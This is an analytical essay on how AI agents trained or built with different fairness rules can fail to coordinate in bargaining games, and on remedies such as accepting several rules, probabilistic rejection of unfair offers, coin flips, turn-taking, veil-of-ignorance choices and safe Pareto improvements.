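An agent that accepts any offer better than its fallback is easy to exploit, which is one reason to build an agent that rejects unfair offers. Torges suggests that agents could also learn to reject unfair offers in training or by imitating people, and that agents trained separately could learn different standards of fairness. People's standards also seem to differ between societies. Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%.

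### What happened when agents trained apart

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether agents that had learned to cooperate with one partner could cooperate with another. Two of their four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an existing coin-collecting game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, a repeated version of the two-scheme game and the lopsided coin game they built, are bargaining problems.

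Agents were trained with two methods. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adjusts an agent's behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns, and the developer doesn't specify a fairness rule. With the other method, a norm-based algorithm, the developer chooses a welfare function. Some of these agents maximised the total payoff, and others maximised the total minus a penalty for gaps between the two players' recent earnings.

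Each agent played with the partner it had trained with and with partners from separate training runs. A pair scored 1 if it reached the best possible outcome under either welfare function and 0 if cooperation failed completely, so no pair lost points for preferring one function to the other.

In the two games with an obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, agents from separate runs that shared a welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and cooperation fell sharply when their welfare functions differed. In the lopsided coin game, two utilitarian agents from separate runs scored 0.82, but a utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored 0.12.

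In this game, the player who gains less from the shared coins can make up for it by occasionally taking a coin of its own. A utilitarian agent sometimes mistook this for cheating and punished it. In the repeated two-scheme game, by contrast, the agents didn't classify a mismatch as cheating, but they had no other way to respond to it, so they kept mismatching.

LOLA agents from separate training runs also failed to coordinate in the repeated two-scheme game, because the runs had settled on different efficient outcomes. Developers can therefore produce agents that follow conflicting rules even if no developer chose a rule.

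These were very small systems with full knowledge of each other's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues also discarded some runs, including ones in which agents trained to maximise the total payoff learned the equal outcome instead. Discarding them made the comparison cleaner, but a developer who specifies a rule may not always get an agent that follows it.

### Agents that accept several rules

To remedy this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent started with one function and picked again at random if its partner seemed to be following another function in the set. It punished only behaviour that fit none of them. Coordination failed only when the two agents' sets did not overlap. In the lopsided coin game, a utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with a partner that accepted both the utilitarian function and the alternative, compared with 0.12 with a partner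 that accepted only the alternative.

Suppose both firms in the repeated two-scheme game accept both rules, start with their favourites, and pick again with even odds after every mismatch. They lose two meetings on average and then settle on either scheme with equal probability. If B accepts only the egalitarian rule, they still lose two meetings on average but always settle on scheme 2, so A, the more flexible firm, ends up with B's preferred rule.

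Choosing between strictness and flexibility is therefore the same game as choosing between committing to a favourite scheme and waiting, except for the meetings lost at the start.

A firm can also accept both rules but favour one of them. If A picks scheme 1 nine times out of ten and B picks each scheme half the time, they settle on scheme 1 in 90% of cases. If B favours scheme 2 just as strongly, neither firm gains an advantage, and they lose between five and six meetings on average instead of two.

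Stastny and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose B's program belongs to a stable egalitarian arrangement in which A gets 2. If B's program let A earn more than 2 by insisting on scheme 1, A would have a reason to insist, and the arrangement would not be stable. B's program must therefore hold A to 2 or less. By the same reasoning, A's program must hold B to 1 or less if it belongs to a stable utilitarian arrangement. When these two programs meet, A gets at most 2 and B at most 1, so their total is at most 3, instead of the 4 or 5 that either scheme would give them.

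*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) looks for the same problem in a version of the board game Diplomacy adapted to test how well language models cooperate. On one small board, two players border the same neutral province, and only one of them can take it before all the players disband their armies. There is an efficient equilibrium whichever of them takes it, but the two players prefer different equilibria. This proves that the game contains a bargaining problem, but not that language models follow different fairness rules when they play it.

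Torges thinks AI systems may be compatible because they are so similar, or because their developers all adopt the same bargaining module from a third party. But random differences at the start of training can alone produce incompatible rules, as they did for the LOLA agents. Users' instructions could also lead copies of the same model to follow different rules, as the varied deals in the marketplace experiment by Imas and co-authors suggest.

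### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a party should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other party also does worse than it would under the deal the first party considers fair. The rule is meant to let a party be flexible without rewarding excessive demands.

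In a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, constant cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. You consider (12, 12) fair, but the other player wants (9, 14). If you accept, other players will demand the same. You can safely accept (10, 11), however, because the other player gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with you. If the other player sincerely thinks (11, 13) is fair, it can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, since you get less than 11.

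Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, applies the idea to take-it-or-leave-it offers by adding chance. The responder accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer would have done better to make a fair one. Let F be what the proposer would get from the deal that the responder considers fair, D what the proposer demands, and d the proposer's fallback. The probability of acceptance must be below

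(F − d)/(D − d).

Suppose firm B thinks that (3, 1.5), the Nash outcome of the two-scheme game, is fair, but firm A demands (4, 1). The limit on B's probability of accepting is 3/4, so B accepts with a probability just below that. A then expects slightly less than 3, and B expects about 0.75.

B would get 1 by accepting every time, so the policy reduces B's expected payoff by about 0.25 and A's by about 1 when A makes this demand. If A reads B's program first and asks for (3, 1.5) instead, B always accepts and gets 1.5. If A sincerely believes that (4, 1) is fair and won't ask for less, about a quarter of their meetings fail, which is still much better than all of them failing.

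Small disagreements waste little. If A demanded (3.2, 1.4), B could accept about 94% of the time. If B instead rejected every offer below what it considers fair, even this small disagreement would leave them with no deal.

The proposer must also lose something when its demand is rejected. If A could make the same demand twice, it would succeed 15 times out of 16 and average about 3.75, so B's program has to treat repeated demands as a single demand. If A had a fallback of 2 and B still considered (3, 1.5) fair, B could accept A's demand at most half the time.

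People also sometimes reject low offers. Yudkowsky quotes acceptance rates from an experiment in which two people divided $10. The table compares those rates with the results of a formula from the same page, for a responder who considers $5 fair.

| Offer | People accept | Proposer then expects | Formula accepts | Proposer then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $4.99 |
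| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% | $4.97 |

In both cases, the proposer does best by offering $5. People punish very low offers far more than the formula prescribes, which wastes more money. Yudkowsky suggests that the harsher punishment may make sense when some responders are pushovers.

In the discussion of the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful method, which gives each party what the other considers its fair share. If A thinks (4, 1) is fair and B thinks (3, 1.5) is, they get (3, 1). This is the most that stable programs following these two fairness rules could achieve, and it gives B more than the 0.75 it gets by rejecting a quarter of A's demands. But A gets 3 however little it claims B deserves, so A can reduce B's share, or threaten to, without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's method, A loses a little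 each time it increases its demand. If the firms can also negotiate intermediate deals, as in the 2013 version, they can get close to Armstrong's outcome, for example with (2.9, 0.95).

### Can a party call its own demand fair?

Firm A might claim that (4, 1) is fair only because it wants 4. Under B's policy, A would expect slightly less from that claim than the 3 it could get by asking for (3, 1.5), so B doesn't need to know whether A is sincere.

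A can still gain from the claim if other firms give in to it. Suppose a fifth of A's partners always accept (4, 1) and A can't tell which. The rest must then accept less than 69% of the time, instead of 75%, to keep A from gaining. If three quarters of A's partners always give in, the others can't deter A even by refusing every time.

B could also exaggerate, by calling (2, 2) fair. A can protect itself in the same way. If A considers (3, 1.5) fair, it accepts B's demand for (2, 2) just under three times in four, so B expects slightly less than 1.5.

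When both parties exaggerate, both lose. *Cooperative Oracles*, a mathematical version of the 2013 idea, has each player list the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and then picks an efficient outcome from those on both lists. In one example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would each get 1 from full cooperation. Each instead thinks that it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. If both end up with the same payoff u, then

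u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u),

so each gets about 0.77. Their exaggerated claims cost each of them nearly a quarter of what they could have had.

Probabilistic rejection can protect a shared idea of fairness, but it does not determine what that idea should be. If every firm thought (4, 1) was fair, A would accept a request for (3, 1.5) just under two-thirds of the time. B would then average slightly less than 1 from making that request, so it would do better to accept (4, 1). Yudkowsky's 2013 post leaves open which outcome is fair by assuming a "magical" definition of it.

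Firms could revise their ideas of fairness after enough failed deals, but that would give A a reason to persist with its demand until B's idea of fairness moved closer to A's. If neither firm ever revises its idea, a quarter of their meetings may continue to end without a deal.

### Choosing a fairness rule strategically

Economists studied parties with different fairness rules long before anyone trained agents to follow such rules. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the first model to van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. In that model, two parties each name a rule and demand what it gives them. If the demands are incompatible, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a party more than it just demanded. The parties then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, and the process repeats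 as often as necessary.

Nydegger and Owen had students divide a dollar when one of them could take at most 60 cents. The limited player could invoke the Nash rule and demand 50 cents, while the other could invoke the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and demand 62.5 cents.

| Round | Nash demand | Kalai–Smorodinsky demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

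The Nash demand stays at 50 cents because the Nash rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second player's demand falls toward 50 cents as the procedure removes that player's best outcomes, so the second player gains nothing by naming a different rule from the first. Van Damme proved that the Nash rule is the only one that both parties can name in equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

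This result depends on limiting the parties to rules that are efficient, symmetric and unaffected by the units of utility, and that give a party at least as much when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. These conditions exclude the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which both depend on the units. In the two-scheme game, every remaining rule selects the fair coin flip, so the parties have nothing to dispute. If the parties could use the excluded rules, A could demand 4 and B could demand 2. No outcome gives either firm more than that, so the procedure would remove none, and the firms would repeat the same demands forever.

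The result also depends on the procedure. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's version can produce inefficient outcomes, and modified it while keeping the same conclusion. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, used a different procedure to support the Nash rule for any number of parties, with no restriction on the rules they may name. But *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) describes how Chun changed van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that it favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every game. Two developers who accept this approach could therefore still argue over which procedure to use.

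An experiment confirms how much the procedure matters. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, had 300 students in Spain play in groups of three. The players claimed 49, 46 and 5 from a fund of 20, and each named one of three rules for dividing it. One rule made the awards as equal as possible, another made the losses as equal as possible, and the third divided the fund in proportion to the claims. The experiment used three procedures, each of which let a different player impose their preferred rule. Under each procedure, that player's rule was the outcome in 96% to 98% of plays.

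In a fourth procedure, no player had this power, and players who did not name the most popular rule paid a small fine. When the instructions described a bankrupt bank, all three players named the proportional rule in 89% of the last ten rounds. When players saw only a table of payoffs, the share fell to 66%, and nearly all the other rounds ended without full agreement.

The proportional rule was an easy compromise because it was the middle player's first choice and the other two players' second choice. Firms that consider only schemes 1 and 2 have no such middle option.

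## Coin flips, turn-taking and agreement before interests are known

A coin flip gives the two firms a middle option without requiring them to agree on what is fair. If a fair public coin picks the scheme at each meeting, firm A averages 3 and firm B averages 1.5. A procedure is neutral when it treats the parties alike without judging the outcomes, but it can still produce an unfair result. Here, each firm has the same chance of getting its favourite scheme, but A averages twice as much as B.

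Krawczyk's *A model of procedural and distributive fairness* measures procedural justice by comparing a party's expected payoff with the group's average. By that measure the coin flip is unfair, because it favours A, whose expected payoff of 3 is above the average of 2.25.

A coin flip requires little information, since nobody has to compare A's units with B's or work out what would happen without a deal. If each firm names a scheme and the coin decides whose choice they use, neither has a reason to lie, because naming the scheme it likes less could only hurt it. In this game the coin gives the same result as the Nash rule, but if A had a fallback of 2, the Nash rule would always pick scheme 1, while the coin would still sometimes pick scheme 2. With a fallback of 2.5, A would want to walk away whenever the coin picked scheme 2, although before the flip it would willingly commit to accepting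 the result.

### Why both firms obey the coin

The coin flip is a correlated equilibrium, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, in which nobody gains by disobeying a shared signal. A firm that doesn't use the scheme the coin picks causes a mismatch and gets nothing, so no program has to threaten anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin alone would not produce cooperation, because a player told to cooperate earns more by defecting.

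A coin that picks scheme 1 nine times out of ten is also a correlated equilibrium, so the firms need a separate reason to use even odds. They also need a coin that neither of them can rig.

Combining random bits from both programs works if the firms submit their programs at the same moment. If B can read A's bit before choosing its own, B controls the result. The standard repair, which the computer scientist Manuel Blum described in the early 1980s for two people flipping a coin by telephone, has each side commit to its bit before seeing the other's:

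1. Each program picks a random bit, 0 or 1, and a long random number.
2. Each publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two together. The fingerprint hides the bit but makes it impractical to change later.
3. When both fingerprints are out, the programs reveal their bits and numbers, and each checks the other's against the fingerprint.
4. If the bits match, they use scheme 1. If not, they use scheme 2.

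One honestly random bit is again enough to make the coin fair.

The program that reveals second can compute the result before the other can, and could fake a lost connection if its firm has lost. To prevent this, the scheme can treat silence as a forfeit and use the option the other firm prefers. A firm that has lost then gains nothing by going silent, but an honest firm with a bad connection sometimes forfeits too. The firms could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a public source of random numbers, if they trust whoever runs it.

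### Who draws up the list?

A random draw can favor one party if that party can add schemes to the list. Suppose A writes a second version of scheme 1 with trivial changes, and the programs draw one of the three schemes at random. Scheme 1 now wins two times out of three, and the averages move to 3.33 for A and 1.33 for B. With nine versions of scheme 1 against one of scheme 2, they would be 3.8 and 1.1. B can write copies as well, and then the split depends on how many versions each of them writes.

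One reply is that copies are easy to detect when everyone can read the code, so two schemes that prescribe the same play in every test game can share one ticket in the draw. But A can make its second version slightly different, and someone must then decide how different a scheme has to be to count separately.

Drawing a firm at random and using the scheme it names makes copies useless, but it also rewards extreme proposals. If A may name any scheme, it could propose one that pays itself 4.5 and B 0.1. With an even chance of this or scheme 2, A averages 3.25 and B 1.05, and the total falls from 4.5 to 4.3. The firms could require every proposal to leave the other side some minimum, but to set it they would have to judge outcomes, which the coin was meant to avoid. A company that registers two subsidiaries would also get two entries in the draw.

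I think the best defence of the coin is more modest than a claim of pure neutrality.

The firms have to agree on the list before the coin flip. Both can see if a list is padded or a proposal is greedy, but neither can see if the other has misreported its utility.

### When the loser wants another flip

If the firms flip a coin once and adopt the winning scheme permanently, the losing firm has a reason to reopen the choice. Under scheme 1, B gets 1 per meeting but would average 1.5 from a new flip. Under scheme 2, A gets 2 but would average 3. A program cannot back out of a flip without its counterpart detecting it, but a developer can always release a new program.

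Flipping at every meeting lowers the stakes of each flip. Over 100 meetings, A's average would be between 2.8 and 3.2 about 95% of the time. The agents must be able to run either scheme at any meeting, which is harder if the firms have built one scheme into other systems.

People seem more willing to accept a bad result from a fair draw. *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels 2005) tested this with variants of the ultimatum game. As Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012) describe the design in *Everyone Wants a Chance*, the proposer in one version could offer either an equal split or an unequal one. In another, the proposer could offer either the unequal split or a lottery that gave both players the same chance of winning everything. Responders treated the unequal offer almost the same in both versions, as if it were as bad for the proposer to pass up a fair lottery as a fair division.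 Bolton and colleagues also found that when a random draw made the offer instead of a person, responders accepted an unequal result more readily if the draw was unbiased.

Several later replications found that equal chances only partly make up for unequal outcomes, according to Grimalda and colleagues. The lotteries also gave both players the same expected payoff, unlike the coin in the two-scheme game.

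Grimalda and colleagues varied a player's chance of becoming the proposer, usually the better position, from 50% down to 20%, 1% and zero. The more unequal the chances, the less often responders accepted a given offer. But responders accepted significantly more often when they had a 1% chance than when they had none. A dominant developer might therefore win consent by giving up very little. A weighted coin that picks scheme 2 once in a hundred meetings would raise B's average from 1 to just 1.01.

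Some people value the flip for its own sake. Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni (2009), in *Fairness*, put 92 people in pairs and let one member of each pair choose between taking €7.50 and leaving the other nothing, taking €5 each, or flipping a coin between the two. About 30% flipped the coin. When other participants chose between more money and a coffee mug, only 6% flipped. In a hypothetical version, 101 people imagined being a mother with one green candy and two children, only one of whom liked green candy. Two thirds tossed a coin, even though this risked wasting the candy on the child who didn't like it. If the payoffs in the two-scheme game are in money, the coin is similarly wasteful, since it yields 4.5 in total on average and scheme 1 yields 5.

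### Taking turns

The firms can get the same averages without randomness by using scheme 1 at odd meetings and scheme 2 at even ones. Neither firm gains by ignoring the schedule, because it gets nothing when the two use different schemes. An impatient firm will care which scheme comes first, but a single coin flip can settle that.

Grimalda and colleagues found that players accepted even extreme inequality within a round if their chances evened out over the 20 rounds. People also take turns without anyone telling them to. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies in which people who played a repeated game like the two-scheme game settled into alternating.

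Older language models were worse at taking turns. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round, though it coordinated much better when prompted to predict the other player's move first. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports less coordination in such a game when the models could exchange messages, though from a reduced number of runs. These models are long out of date, and their coordination does not prove that they took turns, because two agents can also coordinate perfectly if one always gives way. Developers who want turn-taking would do better to write the schedule into the scheme than to rely on their agents to discover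 it.

Taking turns doesn't help agents that meet only once, and agents that lose count of the turns will mismatch. It also fails if one side controls the timing. Suppose half of the deals are ten times as large as the rest, and A can hold the large ones back until its own turn. Over two meetings, A then gets 40 + 2 = 42 and B gets 10 + 2 = 12. If deal size were unrelated to whose turn it was, A would average 33 and B 16.5. Flipping a coin after the firms have fixed the size of the deal prevents A from gaining this advantage.

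### Choosing before anyone knows its role

The firms could also agree on a scheme before they know which of them it will favour. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic case for this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who write a constitution cannot predict whether they will win or lose later votes, so even selfish people have a reason to prefer rules they could accept either way. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international regimes, the agreed rules by which states manage matters such as fisheries or pollution. He argued that states find it easier to agree when they are unsure how the rules will affect them, and that rules meant to be broad and long-lasting increase this uncertainty.

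John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls imagined people who know even less about themselves. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that people behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance" do not know their own social status, race, gender, assets or abilities. Rawls thought they would choose principles that protect whoever ends up worst off, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare, since each could turn out to be anyone.

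In the two-scheme game, Harsanyi's argument selects scheme 1, which has the higher average across the two roles, while Rawls's selects scheme 2, which is better for the worse-off firm. The veil removes each firm's selfish reason for its choice but does not resolve the conflict between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Firms that know their roles will also see which argument favors them. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments* reports that people judge a procedure's fairness more by what it means for themselves than by what it means for others.

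In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) report five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, on fields that ranged from poor to rich, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could help the worst-off members, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

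In four of the five studies, participants who did not know their field were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, not knowing multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6, enough to raise its share from 50% to 72%. In the other three studies with significant effects, the odds rose by a factor of 2.2 to 9.3. The fifth study labeled the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B", without descriptions, and the effect was not statistically significant. Developers who compare schemes only as tables of payoffs may therefore lose some of the benefit of choosing before they know their interests.

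Choices to help the worst-off also lasted better when participants had made them without knowing their own field. After the harvest, participants got a new field and chose again for a hypothetical round. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen in ignorance kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Most participants who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor field switched, with only 29% and 33% in the two groups keeping to their principle. An agreement to protect the weaker party may therefore be less likely to break down than one to maximise the total.

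This is better evidence for Rawls's prediction than for Harsanyi's, and it favours scheme 2. But the harvest bonus was at most £1.50, and participants had only two principles to choose from. At least the first three studies recruited only people living in the United Kingdom, and the later ones may have done the same. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments found support for mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. In the two-scheme game, a mixed principle that guaranteed B an average of 1.5 would lead to the fair coin.

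### Developers who already know where they stand

The participants did not know their fields because the experimenters withheld the information. Nobody can withhold the equivalent information from a leading AI developer, which knows its market share and can guess which role its agents will usually play.

A partial answer, based on Young's argument, is to make the agreement last longer than anyone can foresee. Suppose B knows that it will have the worse role for the first n years and expects an even chance of either role after that. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, scheme 1 gives B n + 2.5(10 − n), and scheme 2 gives it 20, so B prefers scheme 1 if n is at most three. In a five-year agreement, B prefers scheme 1 only if n is at most one. But Fearon argues that a longer agreement also makes it more worthwhile to hold out for better terms. Which effect is stronger depends on how soon the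 firms become unable to predict their roles, and in AI that may be very soon.

The firms can also combine the procedures by flipping a coin each time they meet during the years they can foresee and using scheme 1 afterwards. If they can foresee n years, B gets 1.5n + 2.5(10 − n) over ten years, which is more than it gets under scheme 2 when n is below five. A developer that expects to keep the better role throughout would still prefer scheme 1 from the start, and will accept the coin flips only if it doubts it could impose scheme 1 alone.

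## Improvements that leave the split alone

A developer that expects to get its preferred scheme has little reason to accept a coin flip. It may still agree to limit the damage from a standoff, because a standoff hurts it too. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties play a game so that each does at least as well as it would have under the original way of playing, whatever that was. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea. The parties can accept such a change without agreeing on how to divide the gains, or even predicting how the original game would have divided them.

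### Replacing a war with a lottery

DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each of two countries, A and B. A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 3 by fighting. War then gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 1. The lottery gives them averages of 6 and 4, because each country has the same chance of getting the territory as in a war but avoids the losses from fighting.

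The lottery is safe only if both countries keep bargaining as if failure still meant war. If failure did mean war, A would accept any share above 3 to avoid it, so the two might settle on 5 each. But if A knows that failure leads only to a lottery worth 6 to A, it has a reason to reject that deal. B would then be worse off, with 4 instead of 5.

Making conflict less harmful can encourage tougher demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. The remedy is for the parties to commit to making the demands they would have made anyway, and to replacing war with a less harmful outcome only after those demands have proved incompatible.

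### How people play an altered game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version, each principal sends a representative to play for it. The principals can jointly tell the representatives to play a different game, with other options or other payoffs. Nobody knows how the representatives would play either game, so the argument needs assumptions that link the two:

1. Removing an option that is always worse than some other option doesn't change how the representatives play.
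2. They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and in the zero point and unit of each player's payoffs.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) apply these assumptions to a dispute between two countries over a newly navigable seaway. Each country can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. It could also claim the entire seaway, including the other's waters, but announcing a claim to the disputed part alone always serves it better, so the larger claims play no role under the first assumption.

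The countries agree to play a "token game" instead. Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers together and do what their agreement prescribes for that pair of words.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
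| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so by the second assumption the countries choose as they would have with the old payoffs. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4.) No outcome is worse for either country, and most are better.

The extra value comes from options that neither country would have used alone. If both claim the entire seaway, one by navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1 respectively. With a lottery that gives country 1 the better position two thirds of the time, country 1 averages 5 and country 2 averages 2.

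Other parties can check afterwards whether the countries did what the papers prescribed, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce the agreement. A change to a representative's goals is harder to verify, because the other side has to see how the representative makes decisions. Token games may therefore suit agents built on neural networks that nobody can fully interpret.

An outsider can use the same reasoning. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone who must decide which of two games a pair of friends will play. The outsider can sometimes tell that one game is better for both friends without predicting which equilibrium they will reach.

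Token games cannot improve the two-scheme game, however. Its two matching outcomes, (4, 1) and (2, 2), are both efficient, so a safe improvement cannot change them. Any formula that multiplies firm A's payoffs by one number, adds another, and leaves 4 and 2 unchanged must also leave its mismatch payoff of 0 unchanged. Raising the mismatch payoff would therefore make a mismatch less bad relative to the other outcomes, which would give the firms a reason to insist on their favourite schemes.

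### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues accept this change in relative costs and ask whether the parties would still want the improvement. They start with a renegotiation program, which wraps around whatever program a firm would otherwise have submitted:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the original program.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would have done against each other.
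3. Compare the two firms' proposed replacements for that outcome. A replacement must be at least as good for both firms.
4. If the proposals match, carry them out. If not, play the original outcome.

A firm appears to lose nothing by adding this wrapper. It gets its original result if the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different, and something at least as good if the proposals match. The argument assumes that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate.

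Step 4 is the weak point, because the firms may propose different replacements. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, illustrates this with the war. One side might accept only a lottery with the same odds as the war, and the other only a lottery with even odds. They would then fight, although both prefer either lottery to fighting. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

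### A floor of (2, 1)

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem by letting each program accept a set of replacements instead of just one. Suppose firm A's original program accepts only scheme 1 and firm B's accepts only scheme 2. A can add to its set every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and gives A between 2 and 4. B could have got 1 by giving in completely, so this offer doesn't reward B for holding out. B can add every outcome that gives A exactly 2 and gives B between 1 and 2.

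The two additions overlap at one point, (2, 1), where each firm gets what it would get by conceding. The firms can reach this point by using a shared random signal to choose scheme 1, scheme 2 or no deal with equal odds.

The main theorem generalises this example. Any program that might leave a party with less than its worst efficient outcome has an extended version that the party likes at least as well. If all parties extend their programs, each gets at least its worst efficient payoff. In the two-scheme game, a mismatch then gives the parties at least (2, 1) instead of (0, 0).

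Each program's set has to depend on the other program. If A offered (2, 1) to every partner, it might get (2, 1) with one that would otherwise have agreed to something better for A. When the sets overlap at several points, the programs also need a common rule for picking one. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this rule is not a new source of conflict, because a firm can get the same result under any rule by changing its set.

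The result requires that parties submit their programs independently, can read each other's programs perfectly, and know each other's payoffs. Each must also believe that extending its set won't make the others bargain harder. Even then, the theorem shows only that a party expects to lose nothing by extending its set. To conclude that parties will do so, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a party breaks ties in favor of the program open to more agreements.

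This approach also can't guarantee more than the floor, because parties have no incentive to go beyond it under some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions. In the two-scheme game, the floor equals the most that stable programs with conflicting fairness rules can get from each other, by Stastny and colleagues' argument.

If the firms keep choosing schemes at random as they did in the original equilibrium, replacing each mismatch with the floor of (2, 1) raises their average payoffs from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.44 and 1.22. They still have no basis for dividing the remaining gains, because every mixture of (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives each firm at least its floor payoff.

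### Does the floor change what the firms demand?

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, DiGiovanni says that the agenda's main examples of these improvements preserve the parties' bargaining power, because each party makes the same demands as in its original strategy. DiGiovanni qualifies this claim with "all else equal", which sets aside the possibility that parties choose different strategies because they expect the improvement.

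The two-scheme game shows how much this qualification matters. Suppose A is sure that any mismatch will end at (2, 1). If A uses scheme 2, it gets 2 whatever B does. If A insists on scheme 1, it gets 4 when B gives way and 2 when B doesn't, so insisting can only help. B has the same reason to insist on scheme 2, where it gets 2 when A gives way and 1 when A doesn't, because it always gets 1 with scheme 1.

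Both firms may therefore insist every time and always end up with (2, 1). That is better than the random equilibrium, but each firm gets a third less than it would by flipping a fair coin, which averages (3, 1.5). Firms that would otherwise agree to flip a coin could lose by adopting the floor.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to prevent this:

- *Participation independence*: a party demands the same whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement.
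- *Foreknowledge independence*: a party demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% of a resource from every counterpart, but only because it expects most of them to soften the consequences of a clash. If it knew that a particular counterpart would not, it would demand 50%.

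Readable code helps much more with the first condition. B can read A's program to see how it treats partners that don't renegotiate, but B can't tell from the code what A's developer would have written without expecting renegotiation. DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

The agenda also identifies a flaw in the published construction. The extended program offers the floor to any program that renegotiates in the right format, so the other side has little to lose by making its program more aggressive. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

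I would therefore accept the claim about bargaining power for the change itself, but not for how the firms respond to it. A token game that satisfies the second assumption is safer in this respect because it keeps the relative stakes the same.

### Who gains from the improvement?

Even an improvement that preserves everyone's incentives can benefit only one side. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments to token games. If the payoffs are in money, their method does improve the two-scheme game:

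| Token outcome | Original payoffs | Best payoffs with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose scheme 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose scheme 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Mismatch | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Suppose, for example, that when both firms choose scheme 2, they use scheme 1 instead and A pays B 1. A's payoffs are now half the old ones plus 2, and B's are unchanged, so the strategic structure is the same. All the gains go to A. B can't gain anything, because (4, 1) already has the largest possible total and must stay fixed, and any formula of this kind that kept B's payoff of 1 fixed and raised its payoff of 2 would lower its payoff of 0. B therefore has no reason to oppose the change or to help bring it about.

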